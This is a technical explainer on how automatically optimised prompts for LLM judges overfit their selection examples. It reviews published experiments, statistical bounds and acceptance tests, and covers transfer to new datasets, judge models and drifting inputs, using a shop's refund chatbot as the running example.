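A judge prompt can overfit even though the model's weights never change, because the prompt can hold information about the labelled examples. For example, the patch about the kettle bought 41 days ago corrects one verdict in the feedback set but doesn't help the model judge the next late refund. *TextReg* (2026), which presents a method for limiting overfitting, reports that overfitted prompts often grow longer and accumulate narrow instructions like this one.

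A prompt can also overfit when every rule in it is sensible and general, because the developer keeps whichever wording scores best on the same 50 selection answers each round, and part of each improvement is luck on those answers. Hu and Tang measured how this luck builds up when small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. After 11 to 20 rounds, the selection score overstated the gain by 13.6 points with 16 selection examples, 7.2 points with 64 and 1.7 points with 256. On a task of sorting bank queries, with 16 selection examples, the selection score rose by 12.5 points, but accuracy on 600 unseen examples ended 0.6 points below the seed prompt's.

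Early researchers worried less about overfitting. Yang and colleagues normally ran OPRO without a selection set. To check for overfitting, they set aside a third of the examples for validation and found that accuracy there rose and fell with accuracy on the training third. They argued that overfitting does little harm if every candidate overfits to a similar extent, because the best candidate still ranks first. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) also used no selection set, after finding correlations of 0.45 to 0.55 between training and validation accuracy. With correlations of that size, the top prompt on one set can easily be ordinary on the other. Even if the ranking is right, the winner's score overstates the judge's accuracy.

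### Changed verdicts in 17 rewritten prompts

The most detailed evidence comes from RFDPO, Mitra and Mahmud's method, which records every answer that an edit corrects or breaks. GPT-5 rewrote prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini for up to three rounds. The tasks were deciding whether statements are hearsay, answering exam questions in six subjects, following output constraints, removing private details from requests and solving competition maths problems. Only the hearsay task resembles judging. Of 19 runs, 17 ended with a rewritten prompt, and those prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the selection examples and 5.2 points on the test examples.

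| Task and model | Selection gain (points) | Test gain (points) | Test answers corrected | Test answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Output constraints, GPT-4o-mini | +15.8 | +4.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Output constraints, GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| Private details, GPT-4o-mini | +13.3 | +10.5 | 7 | 3 |
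| Private details, GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |
| Competition maths, GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |
| Exam questions, ten prompts | +2.9 | +2.6 | 48 | 31 |

The average difference of 2.7 points is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks. The difference varies so much between runs that its standard error is about 2.0 points, and in six of the 17 runs the test gain was larger than the selection gain. Of the twelve prompts that raised the selection score, nine also raised test accuracy, and the other three each got one fewer test example right.

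The hearsay results are more worrying. With GPT-4o-mini, the score on the 25 selection examples rose from 68% to 80% while test accuracy fell from 71.4% to 69.4%, and 17 of the 49 test verdicts changed. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the selection score reached 96%, but the prompt got only one more test example right. That prompt sets out a six-step procedure, starting with whether there is a statement and whether someone made it outside court, and has no case-specific patches. A lawyer would probably find it reasonable, so even a prompt that reads like a general rule can get most of its selection gain from fitting the selection examples.

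Mitra and Mahmud told GPT-5 not to reuse the scenario of any example, even with the names changed. When they searched the final prompts for eight-word sequences from the datasets, 16 of the 19 had none, and the other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or a true/false answer pattern. The search would miss paraphrased examples.

They also ran ten more searches on hearsay with GPT-4o-mini. In five of them, GPT-5 received a list of the answers its last edit had changed. On average, the selection score rose by 4.8 points and test accuracy fell by 5.3 with the list, while the score rose by 2.4 and accuracy fell by 5.7 without it. So the loss in the original run was not a fluke of one search. But all ten searches continued from the same first rewrite and used the same 49 test examples, so an unlucky rewrite or an unusual test set could still explain it. Random variation in the model's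 output is a less likely cause of the changed verdicts, because one result in 42 changed when Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on the output constraints.

A model that rewrites a prompt can store answers in it if it is given enough of them. When Mitra and Mahmud gave GPT-5 the test examples in a separate hearsay experiment, test accuracy reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% after a normal search and 68.8% with the seed prompt. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not fit a set of 30 questions in ten passes, even when their labels were consistently wrong. One likely reason for the difference is that Claude received three questions at a time, whereas GPT-5 received every error and every correct answer in its feedback set at once.

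*MAGE* (2026) reports a much larger loss, which it attributes to overfitting. GEPA's prompts, optimised on 30 examples, scored 34.0% on 50 test questions, compared with 62.4% for the seed prompt. The gap is too wide to be luck, but prompts that spoil the format of the answers could also cause it, and that would be a different fault that is easier to fix.

### How far a selection score can be from the truth

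Statistics puts a limit on the error. Take one prompt that someone wrote before seeing the selection set. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its accuracy on n answers differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For K such prompts, the probability that at least one of them is that far off is at most K times as large. Setting 2K·exp(−2nε²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

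gap ≤ sqrt( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) ), with probability at least 1 − δ

The limit applies to all K prompts at once, so it covers the winner. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, it is about 26 points for 50 answers and 9 points for 400. A winner's score is typically inflated by much less, because the limit allows for the worst case. K appears only inside a logarithm, so adding candidates loosens the limit slowly.

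This argument requires the K prompts to be fixed before anyone uses the selection set. That holds in round 1 of the shop's search but not in round 2, because the reviser then rewrites the prompt that won on those 50 answers. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish three ways a search can accept a change that isn't a real improvement: picking the best of several candidates, testing many times, and writing later candidates in response to earlier results on the same examples. Standard corrections for multiple tests account for the first two but not the third, which arises only when a search reuses its examples.

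Sun and colleagues get around the dependence by limiting what the reviser learns. It hears which candidate won, if any, and gets no scores or individual verdicts. It's then possible to count every prompt the search could have produced. Suppose the reviser writes 20 candidates per round. Round 1 has 21 possible outcomes, since the developer may also keep the current prompt. Each outcome could lead to a different 20 candidates in round 2, so the limit has to cover 20 + 21 × 20 = 440 prompts, although the reviser writes only 40. After five rounds the count is about 4.1 million. The table applies the formula with δ = 0.05:

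| What the limit has to cover | Number of prompts | Gap with 50 answers (points) | Gap with 400 answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1 | 19 | 7 |
| 20 candidates written in advance | 20 | 26 | 9 |
| Five rounds of 20, only the winner revealed | 4.1 million | 43 | 15 |
| Every prompt of up to 20 tokens | about 10^100 | over 100 | 54 |

The counting argument has to cover many more outcomes if the reviser also receives the scores, and it no longer applies if the reviser reads the selection examples themselves, as in RFDPO.

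Sun and colleagues turn the count into an acceptance rule called REUSE. For each candidate, the rule counts the examples that it corrects and those that it breaks, and calculates how likely a result at least that good would be if the candidate were no better. In round t, after q earlier acceptances, this probability may be no more than

α / [ t(t+1) · (q+1)(q+2) · C(t−1, q) · K^(q+1) ]

where α is the permitted chance of making any false acceptance in the whole search and C(t−1, q) is the number of ways to place q acceptances among the earlier rounds. With the shop's 36 candidates and α = 0.05, the limit in round 1 is 0.00035. A candidate would have to correct at least 12 selection answers and break none. If the seed prompt is wrong on 12 of the 50, that means a perfect score, so the rule is too strict for such a small set.

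The experiments used far more data and tuned ordinary machine learning classifiers instead of prompts. A Qwen model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, with 2,000 examples for deciding which to keep. Over 30 runs, a plain keep-if-better rule accepted about 390 changes, of which 75 were not improvements on unseen data. REUSE accepted far fewer changes, all of them improvements on unseen data. With 2,000 examples, keep-if-better's false acceptances did little harm. The final gains were almost the same, at 7.04 points for keep-if-better and 7.02 for REUSE, and keep-if-better overstated its gain by only 0.43 points.

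### Prompt length

A longer prompt can hold more details of individual examples. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, relate the possible gap to the prompt's length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. For any prompt of at most L tokens, with a vocabulary of T tokens and n examples, they prove that

gap ≤ [ sqrt( 8L · ln(T+1) ) + sqrt( 0.5 · ln(1/δ) ) ] / sqrt(n), with probability at least 1 − δ

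The result holds for every prompt up to that length, regardless of how the search found it or how many rounds it ran. But it is almost uninformative for labelled sets of realistic size. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, guaranteeing a gap of 10 points or less would take about 195,000 labelled examples. Counting all possible prompts with the earlier formula gives a limit on the gap about four times smaller (the last row of the table), but the same guarantee would still take nearly 12,000 examples.

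Yu and colleagues also prove that any guarantee covering every possible model must depend on prompt length. For 50 examples and the same vocabulary, they construct a model and a dataset for which a 19-token prompt is right on the whole sample but wrong on at least 90% of all cases. The prompt in this construction is a code for the 50 answers. A real judge doesn't read its instructions that way, so the theorem supports the general advice to keep the prompt short relative to the data but doesn't predict how much a given judge will overfit.

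In practice, long prompts sometimes do well on new data. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of rewriting prompts for DeepSeek-V3.1, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviser. In the SAGE method, several agents write code to analyse the errors before they edit the prompt. The other two methods were a random search and a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates earlier prompts. On FiNER, which involves classifying items in financial text, the SAGE method kept adding rules for telling similar categories apart until the prompt reached about 12,000 tokens, while the other methods' prompts levelled off near 3,000.

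SAGE had the highest training accuracy on FiNER but not the highest test accuracy, and Zhu and colleagues attribute poor results on unseen examples to the growing prompt. The test scores hardly support this. SAGE's prompts scored 76.5%, compared with 77.5% for the random search, 76.2% for the genetic algorithm and 70.7% with no optimisation. With 441 test examples, a one-point difference could easily be chance. The extra 9,000 tokens, which a judge would have to process on every answer, evidently gave SAGE no advantage over the other two methods, but its prompts still scored 5.8 points higher than no optimisation.

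AppWorld is a set of tasks that an agent carries out in phone and web apps. SAGE produced the shortest prompts, at about 1,500 tokens, and the agent completed 79.2% of the test tasks with them. It completed 79.8% with the genetic algorithm's prompts, which were twice as long. Length alone is therefore a poor sign of overfitting. It probably matters more whether each added rule covers many cases, as it would if it fixed one underlying fault.

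Some evidence from a judging task favours short prompts. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments are hate speech. A search for accuracy alone produced a long question that listed several characteristics of the targeted group and required an intent to cause harm or marginalise. Its error on the examples used in the search was 8.7%, compared with 17.5% for a handwritten one-line question. On the test set, their errors were almost the same, 14.1% and 14.5%, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from fitting the search examples.

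Madras and colleagues then changed what the search was aiming for. Instead of counting possible prompts, their limit uses the probability P(p) that a language model would write prompt p, given a short description of the task. In its simplest form,

true error ≤ measured error + sqrt( [ ln(1/P(p)) + ln(n/δ) ] / (2n) )

so an unusual or wordy prompt has to earn its place with a lower measured error. Minimising a limit of this type led to the prompt "Is this hate speech?", with a test error of 11.2%. The guarantee itself was only that the error was below 46.8%, which is too loose to be useful, and the test errors of all the prompts were close enough to be statistically indistinguishable. As a way to choose between two candidates with similar scores, though, a preference for the plainer one costs nothing.

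### An acceptance test on 100 unseen answers

After the shop's search ends, the developer has to decide whether the new prompt is really better than the seed. The judge grades the 100 test answers with both prompts. The new prompt corrects 12 of the seed's verdicts and gets 5 wrong that the seed got right, a net gain of 7 percentage points. Only these 17 answers count in the comparison.

If the prompts were equally good, each of the 17 changed verdicts would be as likely to be a correction as a breakage, like a coin toss. The probability of 12 or more corrections is then

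[ C(17,12) + C(17,13) + … + C(17,17) ] / 2^17 = 9,402 / 131,072 = 0.072

The two-sided p-value also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, so it is twice that, about 0.14. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Two equally good prompts would differ by at least this much about one time in seven, so the result doesn't establish an improvement. It doesn't rule one out either, since the 95% interval for the true gain runs from roughly −1 to +15 points.

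The number of broken verdicts matters as much as the net gain. Six corrections with no breakages would give a p-value of 0.03, even though the net gain would be smaller than the shop's seven. Thirteen corrections with four breakages, a net gain of nine, would give a p-value just under 0.05. By the same test, only two of the nine combinations of task and model in Mitra and Mahmud's study show a clear improvement. Both used GPT-4.1 Mini, one for removing private details (10 corrections, no breakages) and the other for following output constraints (12 corrections, 2 breakages).

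With twice as many answers and the same proportions, 24 corrections and 10 breakages, the p-value would be about 0.02. But the developer has to choose the number of answers in advance, because labelling more after a disappointing result and testing again raises the probability of a false positive. Returning to the search and testing another winner on the same 100 answers also raises it, and would gradually turn the test set into a second selection set.

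A developer who has to choose today can still reasonably prefer the new prompt, since it is more likely to be better than worse and switching takes little effort. It would help to first read the five verdicts that became wrong under the new prompt. If all five are forbidden promises that the judge now passes, the shop may prefer the seed prompt despite its lower accuracy.

### What reduces overfitting

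Enlarging the selection set is the best-supported way to limit overfitting. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the winning prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on unseen examples when the set had 16 examples, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Using the larger set also led to better prompts on TREC, a question-sorting task, where the gain on unseen examples rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for one Qwen model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for a larger one. It made no clear difference on school maths problems. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) found no noticeable gap between results on the 150 clinical notes used to refine its prompts and on 150 held-out notes, though it measured how well different prompts agreed with one another, not with human labels.

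More selection examples also mean more judge runs per candidate. In Hu and Tang's tests of GEPA on TREC, using 256 selection examples made the reported gain accurate, but the real gain was about 19 points with either 16 or 256. With 16, GEPA could try many more prompts within the same budget.

Stopping early saves money and usually loses little. When the newer model Qwen3.5-4B rewrote its own one-sentence instruction, the first round produced between 90% and 112% of the final gain, so later rounds added at most a tenth of that gain and sometimes reduced it. Rewriting a prompt that was already good brought no real improvement on average. With 16 selection examples, four runs each on TREC and on sorting bank queries reported average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points, while real accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0. Extending a GEPA search on TREC with 16 examples from 1,000 to 2,250 scoring calls widened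 the gap between reported and real gains from about 20 points to 26.5 without improving the real gain. The shop's one-line seed will probably benefit from a round or two, but a carefully written policy prompt may not benefit from any.

The best round at which to stop varies between runs. In Mitra and Mahmud's seven runs on tasks other than exam questions, the best selection score came in the first round twice, in the second three times and in the third twice. A safer form of early stopping uses the selection set only once, after the search has ended. Zhu and colleagues used training examples to decide which prompts to keep in each round, then used separate validation examples to choose among the remaining prompts. On AppWorld, the genetic algorithm's validation accuracy fell sharply in later rounds while its training accuracy kept rising, and the prompt with the best validation score had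 the highest test score of any method.

The shop could copy this by using the 50 feedback answers to pick each round's winner and the 50 selection answers only once, to choose among those winners. All the finalists would then exist before the shop used the selection set, as the formula for K fixed prompts requires. However, patches would survive more easily during the search, because the reviser has read the answers that decide each round.

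Using new selection answers in every round would also prevent a prompt's luck from carrying over. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting, with three runs, and it didn't raise the final gain. New answers also don't remove the inflation within a round. Zhu and colleagues used SAGE to improve a mental health chatbot's prompt over eight cycles, each with a new random assignment of users, and promoted the version that brought back the most users the next day. Multiplying the winners' measured gains suggests a total improvement of 29.4%, but correcting for picking the luckiest version each time lowers the estimate to 13.2%. The shop would have to pay reviewers for another 50 labels per round, so it makes more sense to put the extra answers into one larger set.

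Trying fewer candidate prompts is a poor way to reduce overfitting. It tightens the statistical limit only slightly and gives up chances to find a good prompt. On one set of logic puzzles, *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor* compared searches that accepted every rewrite with searches that kept a rewrite only if it scored better. Keeping the best of five candidates per round clearly helped, but with one candidate per round, rejecting rewrites that didn't score better made no significant difference.

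A small set of examples held out from the search can be used to estimate how much of the gain is real. Hu and Tang scored the seed and the current prompt on 64 such examples. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, using about a tenth of the search's budget. The remaining error is still as large as many real gains, so a check of this size can detect that a claimed 20-point improvement doesn't exist, but it can't confirm a 5-point improvement.

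Repeating the whole search shows how much the result depends on chance in the rewriting, which testing a single finished prompt can't show. Searches with the same model, data and settings can end with very different prompts, so *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor* used 30 runs for many of its comparisons. If the shop runs the search five times, the average test gain is a fair estimate of the method's gain on this task. The highest of the five test scores tends to overstate how good that prompt is, because picking the highest score is another round of selection. The developer should instead use the selection set to choose one of the five prompts and report its test score, even if another prompt scored higher on the test.

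## Testing the prompt on new datasets, models and changing inputs

The shop's acceptance test covers only one set of conditions. The 100 test answers were new to the reviser, but they came from the same chatbot and the same months as the feedback answers, and the same judge model graded them. The statistical limits on overfitting also assume that future answers come from the same source as the labelled ones.

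Those conditions can change in three ways. The shop might use the prompt for a sister shop's chatbot, which does the same job for other customers. It might switch to a cheaper judge model. Or its customers' questions might change while the prompt and model stay the same, as in January, when questions about returns replace questions about delivery. A prompt can still work after one of these changes but not another, so each needs its own test.

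The seed prompt remains the baseline in every test. Suppose the new prompt is 84% accurate at the first shop and the seed prompt 77%, while at the sister shop they are 75% and 68% accurate. The new prompt's accuracy is nine points lower at the sister shop because the answers there are harder to judge, but its full seven-point gain over the seed prompt has transferred.

### Another dataset for the same task

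A prompt can improve on unseen examples from one dataset and do worse than the original on a related one. *TextReg* attributes this to prompts that are both long and full of narrow rules. It defines the inefficiency of a prompt p as

inefficiency(p) = number of tokens in p × (1 − average scope of its rules)

A rule's scope is its average relevance, from 0 to 1, to the inputs the prompt might be used on. On a counting task, "list each item before counting" has a high scope and "count tomatoes as vegetables" has a low one. A 60-token prompt with an average scope of 0.8 has an inefficiency of 60 × (1 − 0.8) = 12, and a 300-token prompt with an average scope of 0.3 has an inefficiency of 300 × (1 − 0.3) = 210.

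The method never calculates this number, because nobody can measure scope exactly. It controls length and narrowness separately, in three steps:

1. A model sorts each critique into one of three types: a general rule, a patch for one case or a comment on style. To decide, it looks at the examples behind the critique and at a list of earlier corrections, which records how often each has recurred. Only general rules go on to the reviser.
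2. After each rewrite, a program checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and a model compares the old and new versions to see whether the rules have become narrower.
3. If either has happened, the next request tells the reviser to shorten or generalise the prompt. The correction itself takes priority, so a useful rule can stay even if it adds length.

The researchers optimised prompts on three source tasks: putting three objects in order from clues, tracking three objects through a series of swaps, and solving school maths problems. The target tasks were the same puzzles with five and seven objects, and two other sets of maths problems. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, Qwen2.5-7B ran them during the search, and four other small models took the final tests. The table averages accuracy over those four models, with four searches per optimiser:

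| Target task | Unoptimised prompt | TextGrad | TextGrad with as many model calls as TextReg | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Ordering seven objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Tracking five objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| Tracking seven objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| Maths problems (SVAMP) | 87.4 | 84.5 | not tested | 87.0 |
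| Maths problems (MultiArith) | 95.6 | 93.3 | not tested | 95.7 |

TextGrad's results on the ordering task show why an ordinary test set isn't enough. Its prompts raised accuracy from 91.0% to 92.2% on unseen three-object puzzles, but scored more than five points below the unoptimised prompt on five-object puzzles.

TextReg's largest gain over TextGrad was 11.8 points, for Phi-3.5-mini on ordering five objects. TextReg's prompts scored 57.9% and TextGrad's 46.1%, but the unoptimised prompt scored 57.0%, so almost all of the gain came from avoiding the drop that TextGrad caused. On the tracking tasks, TextReg also clearly beat the unoptimised prompt. With an equal number of model calls, TextGrad trailed TextReg by 0.5 to 5.4 points. On the two source puzzles, TextReg's prompts scored about two points lower than TextGrad's.

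TextGrad's prompts for the puzzles grew from 41 tokens to 351, while TextReg's grew to 160. Another method, REVOLVE, ended with 131 tokens but was about three points less accurate than TextReg on the seven-object puzzles, so having a shorter prompt doesn't fully explain TextReg's result.

These are all reasoning tasks, and a judge may need narrow rules. The 30-day limit matters only for the few answers about late refunds, so it would count as narrow under TextReg's measure, but the shop still needs it.

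### Judge prompts on other judging datasets

Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, tested optimised judge prompts on other judging datasets directly. Their method, Eval-Skill, produces a reusable block of instructions with a workflow and a list of principles. A DeepSeek model writes several versions from 100 labelled cases, and the version with which the judge does best on those cases wins. The judge, Qwen3-8B, then used the instructions from one dataset to pick the better answers in another. The table converts the published percentage changes into accuracy:

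| Target dataset | No added instructions | Its own instructions | Best from another dataset | Worst from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 52.2 | 64.3 | 59.4 | 41.1 |
| Focus (RewardBench 2) | 74.4 | 80.5 | 76.6 | 67.2 |
| Chat (RewardBench) | 94.4 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 81.0 |
| Hard chat (RewardBench) | 64.6 | 72.7 | 68.4 | 64.3 |
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 67.0 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 61.7 |

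Of the 20 transfers among these five datasets, seven raised accuracy and 13 lowered it. All four transfers to the RewardBench chat set lowered accuracy, probably because the judge was already right on 94% of it, leaving little room for improvement. But all six transfers among three sets of maths and reasoning problems raised accuracy, by 6 to 23 points. Which chat reply counts as better depends on what the dataset's builders wanted to reward, while a correct solution is correct in any dataset. Yue and colleagues similarly conclude that the instructions capture the priorities of a particular domain.

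These results come from one set of instructions per dataset, and the RM-Bench chat test had only 79 questions, so individual figures could change if the researchers repeated the search. Even so, the losses of 10 points or more suggest that similar task names are not a good enough reason to reuse a judge prompt.

Even a much larger training set doesn't guarantee large gains on every new benchmark. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) derived judging criteria from about 36,600 pairs of answers, each with one preferred answer, and tested them on other benchmarks. Its system also trains a small network to choose six criteria for each question, so it goes beyond rewriting a prompt. The criteria raised the judge's accuracy from 55.2% to 82.8% on RubricBench, a set of pairs whose answers are hard to tell apart. On three more general benchmarks, average accuracy rose only from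 87.0% to 87.2%.

The average stayed flat despite large changes in both directions on RewardBench 2, where accuracy on following precise instructions rose from 67.5% to 81.9% and accuracy on safety fell from 83.3% to 72.4%. So if the shop tries its prompt at the sister shop, the developer should compare the seed and the new prompt separately on refunds, delivery and other common topics. The two shops may also have different policies, and a 30-day rule that is correct at one would produce wrong verdicts at a shop that allows 14 days.

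### Another judge model

Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, used a simplified version of GEPA to tune prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2, then gave the finished prompts to three other models. The tasks were writing formal algebra proofs and answering graduate-level science questions, neither of which involves judging. They also wrote two prompts by hand for each task, one simple and one with detailed advice. Every published score is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests 36 questions per task, so the table gives the number of correct answers out of 36:

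| Model | Algebra: best handwritten | Algebra: GEPA's starting prompt | Algebra: GEPA's final prompt | Science: best handwritten | Science: GEPA's starting prompt | Science: GEPA's final prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35 | 33 | 36 | 33 | 32 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18 | 18 | 22 | 33 | 32 | 33 |
| GLM 5 | 35 | 33 | 34 | 33 | 32 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 18 | 18 | 30 | 29 | 29 |

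Pandey and colleagues' experiment shows that an optimised prompt may be no better on a new model than one written by hand. GEPA's final prompt scored one question lower than a handwritten prompt in three of the six tests on models other than DeepSeek. On DeepSeek, its lead over the best handwritten prompt was also one question per task. Compared with GEPA's starting prompt, the final prompt scored higher in four of the six tests on other models and never scored lower. The largest gain over the starting prompt on any model was four questions, for GPT-5.4-mini, which was not used in the search. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the gains don't reliably transfer and that the prompts probably capture patterns specific to DeepSeek, but the experiment is too small to show whether they do.

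Larger comparisons also gave mixed results. Shi and colleagues tuned prompts for DeepSeek-V3 with their GRACE method and tried them on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The tuned prompts usually still beat the originals, but the gains were generally smaller, and a few did worse. In the chess experiments of Lesort and colleagues, 31 of 49 transfers between models raised accuracy and 16 lowered it.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts on deciding whether one text follows from another, a task closer to judging. Prompts tuned for one model lowered other models' accuracy by 1.4% on average and changed about 10% of their answers. With 400 test examples, chance alone could move one model's score by up to three points, so the average is more reliable than the result for any single pair of models.

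TextReg tests how much a change of model matters. On tracking seven objects, TextGrad's prompts scored 38.0% with Llama 3 8B when Qwen2.5-7B had run the prompts during the search, and 47.6% when Llama 3 8B had run them then too. In this case, much of TextGrad's apparent failure to transfer to a harder dataset was therefore due to the change of model.

Judging criteria seem to transfer between models better than problem-solving prompts do. *Support Vector Rubrics* learned its criteria with one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and applied them unchanged to four others. The criteria raised the five judges' average accuracy on RubricBench from 57.4% to 80.6%, and every judge gained at least 18 points. Yue and colleagues also report that instructions developed with one judge brought similar gains to others.

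*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and changed the model that wrote the criteria. The judge agreed with human preferences 75.9% of the time without criteria, 77.5% with criteria from the small model Qwen3-VL-8B and 79.2% with Gemini's own. The small model's criteria therefore gave about half the benefit of Gemini's.

One likely reason is that a judge prompt can state what people want, which doesn't depend on the model. Any competent model can apply a 30-day limit once the prompt states it. But advice that compensates for one model's habits, such as "be stricter with 4s and 5s", may make a different model too strict. The choice of grading model also matters when the optimised prompt is for a chatbot. Elganayni and colleagues found that transfer between lenient and strict judges was uneven.

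The new judge must also be able to follow the prompt. Yue and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B didn't reliably follow their full instructions and could do better with the workflow alone. When they wrote one set of instructions for a mixture of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, with a separate branch for each, stronger judges improved but Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B did not. A shop that moves to a cheaper judge may therefore need a shorter prompt. The shop can check by running the seed and optimised prompts on the 100 test answers with the new model, which takes 200 judge runs and no new labels.

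### A later stream of inputs

A judge can gradually agree less with people, even if its model and prompt stay the same, because the answers it grades have changed. Kleinkop and colleagues call this judge drift. Their system, PromptOps, monitors the judge's errors and repeatedly rewrites the prompt while the judge is in use.

They tested it on streams of 500 turns from the German and English shop conversations. After each turn, the system received the average human score from 1 to 5, and it could use only the turns seen so far. The judges were GPT-5.4-nano and an open model, Gemma 4 26B. GPT-5.4 did the rewriting with five optimisers, alone or in combination. One was GEPA, and the others work as follows:

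- SIMBA adds either a rule or worked examples at each step.
- Rubric Synthesis rewrites only the scoring rubric. GPT-5.4 writes 12 rubrics, six from scratch and six based on the current one. In the medium-sized version, the judge tries these and the current rubric on 16 labelled turns, and the best one stays.
- Two further methods leave the instructions alone and search for the best set of worked examples. One uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck. The other, TPE, models which sets have worked well so far.

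The system re-optimised after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. Kleinkop and colleagues first compared 23 configurations without any deliberate shift. Only two, both versions of Rubric Synthesis, were among the best trade-offs between error and cost for both judges. The choice of optimiser, like the prompt, may not carry over to a new judge.

They then built three types of stream in which the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. In one type, called Low–First, the low-scoring conversations presumably came first. The table shows how much lower the GPT judge's error was than with the original, static prompt, as the median of three streams. Negative figures mean a larger error:

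| Method | Before the shift (turns 164–214) | Just after the shift (215–265) | After the next rewrite (266–417) | After the last rewrite (418–500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Synthesis, medium | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| GEPA | 52.8% | 1.1% | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| GEPA, then TPE | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| SIMBA, then Rubric Synthesis | 57.9% | 6.8% | 5.4% | 34.0% |
| TPE alone | 10.5% | 5.1% | 9.3% | 10.9% |

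Rubric Synthesis went from 58% less error than the static prompt to 12% more, then recovered to 25% less. The drop came on new conversations, where the optimised judge's mean absolute error rose from 0.37 to 0.66. The static prompt also did better on them, and the published figures imply that its error fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.6.

On another stream type, called Split, the same method fell much further behind after the shift. It had 55% less error than the static prompt before the shift, 78% more just after it and 106% more after the next scheduled rewrite. It recovered only after the last rewrite, when it had 36% less error. On the third type, its advantage grew from 1% to 27% after the shift, so a change in the inputs can also favour an optimised prompt.

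The rewrite at turn 265 may have failed on the Split streams because the system chose a prompt for the new conversations by testing candidates on old ones. By default, GPT-5.4 wrote new rubrics from the turns since the last rewrite, and the judge compared them on the turns before that. At turn 265, the comparison used turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift. By the last rewrite, half of the comparison turns came from after the shift. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the rubrics had become specialised to earlier feedback, but they don't claim to have shown that overfitting was the cause.

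Gemma's results also depended on the method. On the Low–First streams, the largest version of Rubric Synthesis reduced error by 59% before the shift but increased it by 11% afterward, whereas a longer TPE search reduced error by about 40% both before and after. For the GPT judge, GEPA followed by TPE kept the largest advantage just after the shift. Worked examples may therefore make a judge more stable, but TPE alone helped the GPT judge only a little.

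Some of the improvement over the static prompt may come from defects in that prompt. Its instructions were to compare inputs and score them relative to one another, but the judge received only one response at a time. The published criteria also cover only bias, while the benchmark includes toxicity and personalisation as well.

### Rewriting on a schedule or after errors

With a fixed schedule, the judge had to wait 51 turns after the shift for a new prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues also tried an error trigger, which starts a rewrite when the mean absolute error over the most recent 20 or 50 turns reaches 0.4 or 0.6. They tested it on the Low–First streams with the GPT judge:

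| Trigger | GEPA, overall error | Rubric Synthesis, overall error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 turns, error of 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 20 turns, error of 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 50 turns, error of 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 50 turns, error of 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Fixed schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The most sensitive trigger had the lowest error with both methods. For GEPA, however, the fixed schedule's error is 0.59 here but 0.55 in the paper's main results. If 0.55 is right, the triggers based on 20 turns still helped, but those based on 50 turns brought almost no benefit.

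The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of when rewrites happen from the effect of how many there are. The judge's overall error was above 0.4 even under the best setting, so a threshold of 0.4 probably triggered many rewrites unrelated to the shift. A 20-turn window allows up to 25 rewrites in a stream, compared with six on the fixed schedule. A fixed schedule with as many rewrites might have done as well.

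The study also tested only streams from one benchmark, with three samples of each type, and judges from two model families. The shift changed the mix of scores but not the policy behind them. The system received an accurate human score immediately after every turn, whereas a real shop would label a small share of its answers, days later and with some mistakes. The results show that repeated rewriting can restore a judge's advantage over a static prompt, but not how quickly this would happen in a real shop.

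### When to re-optimise and what to retest

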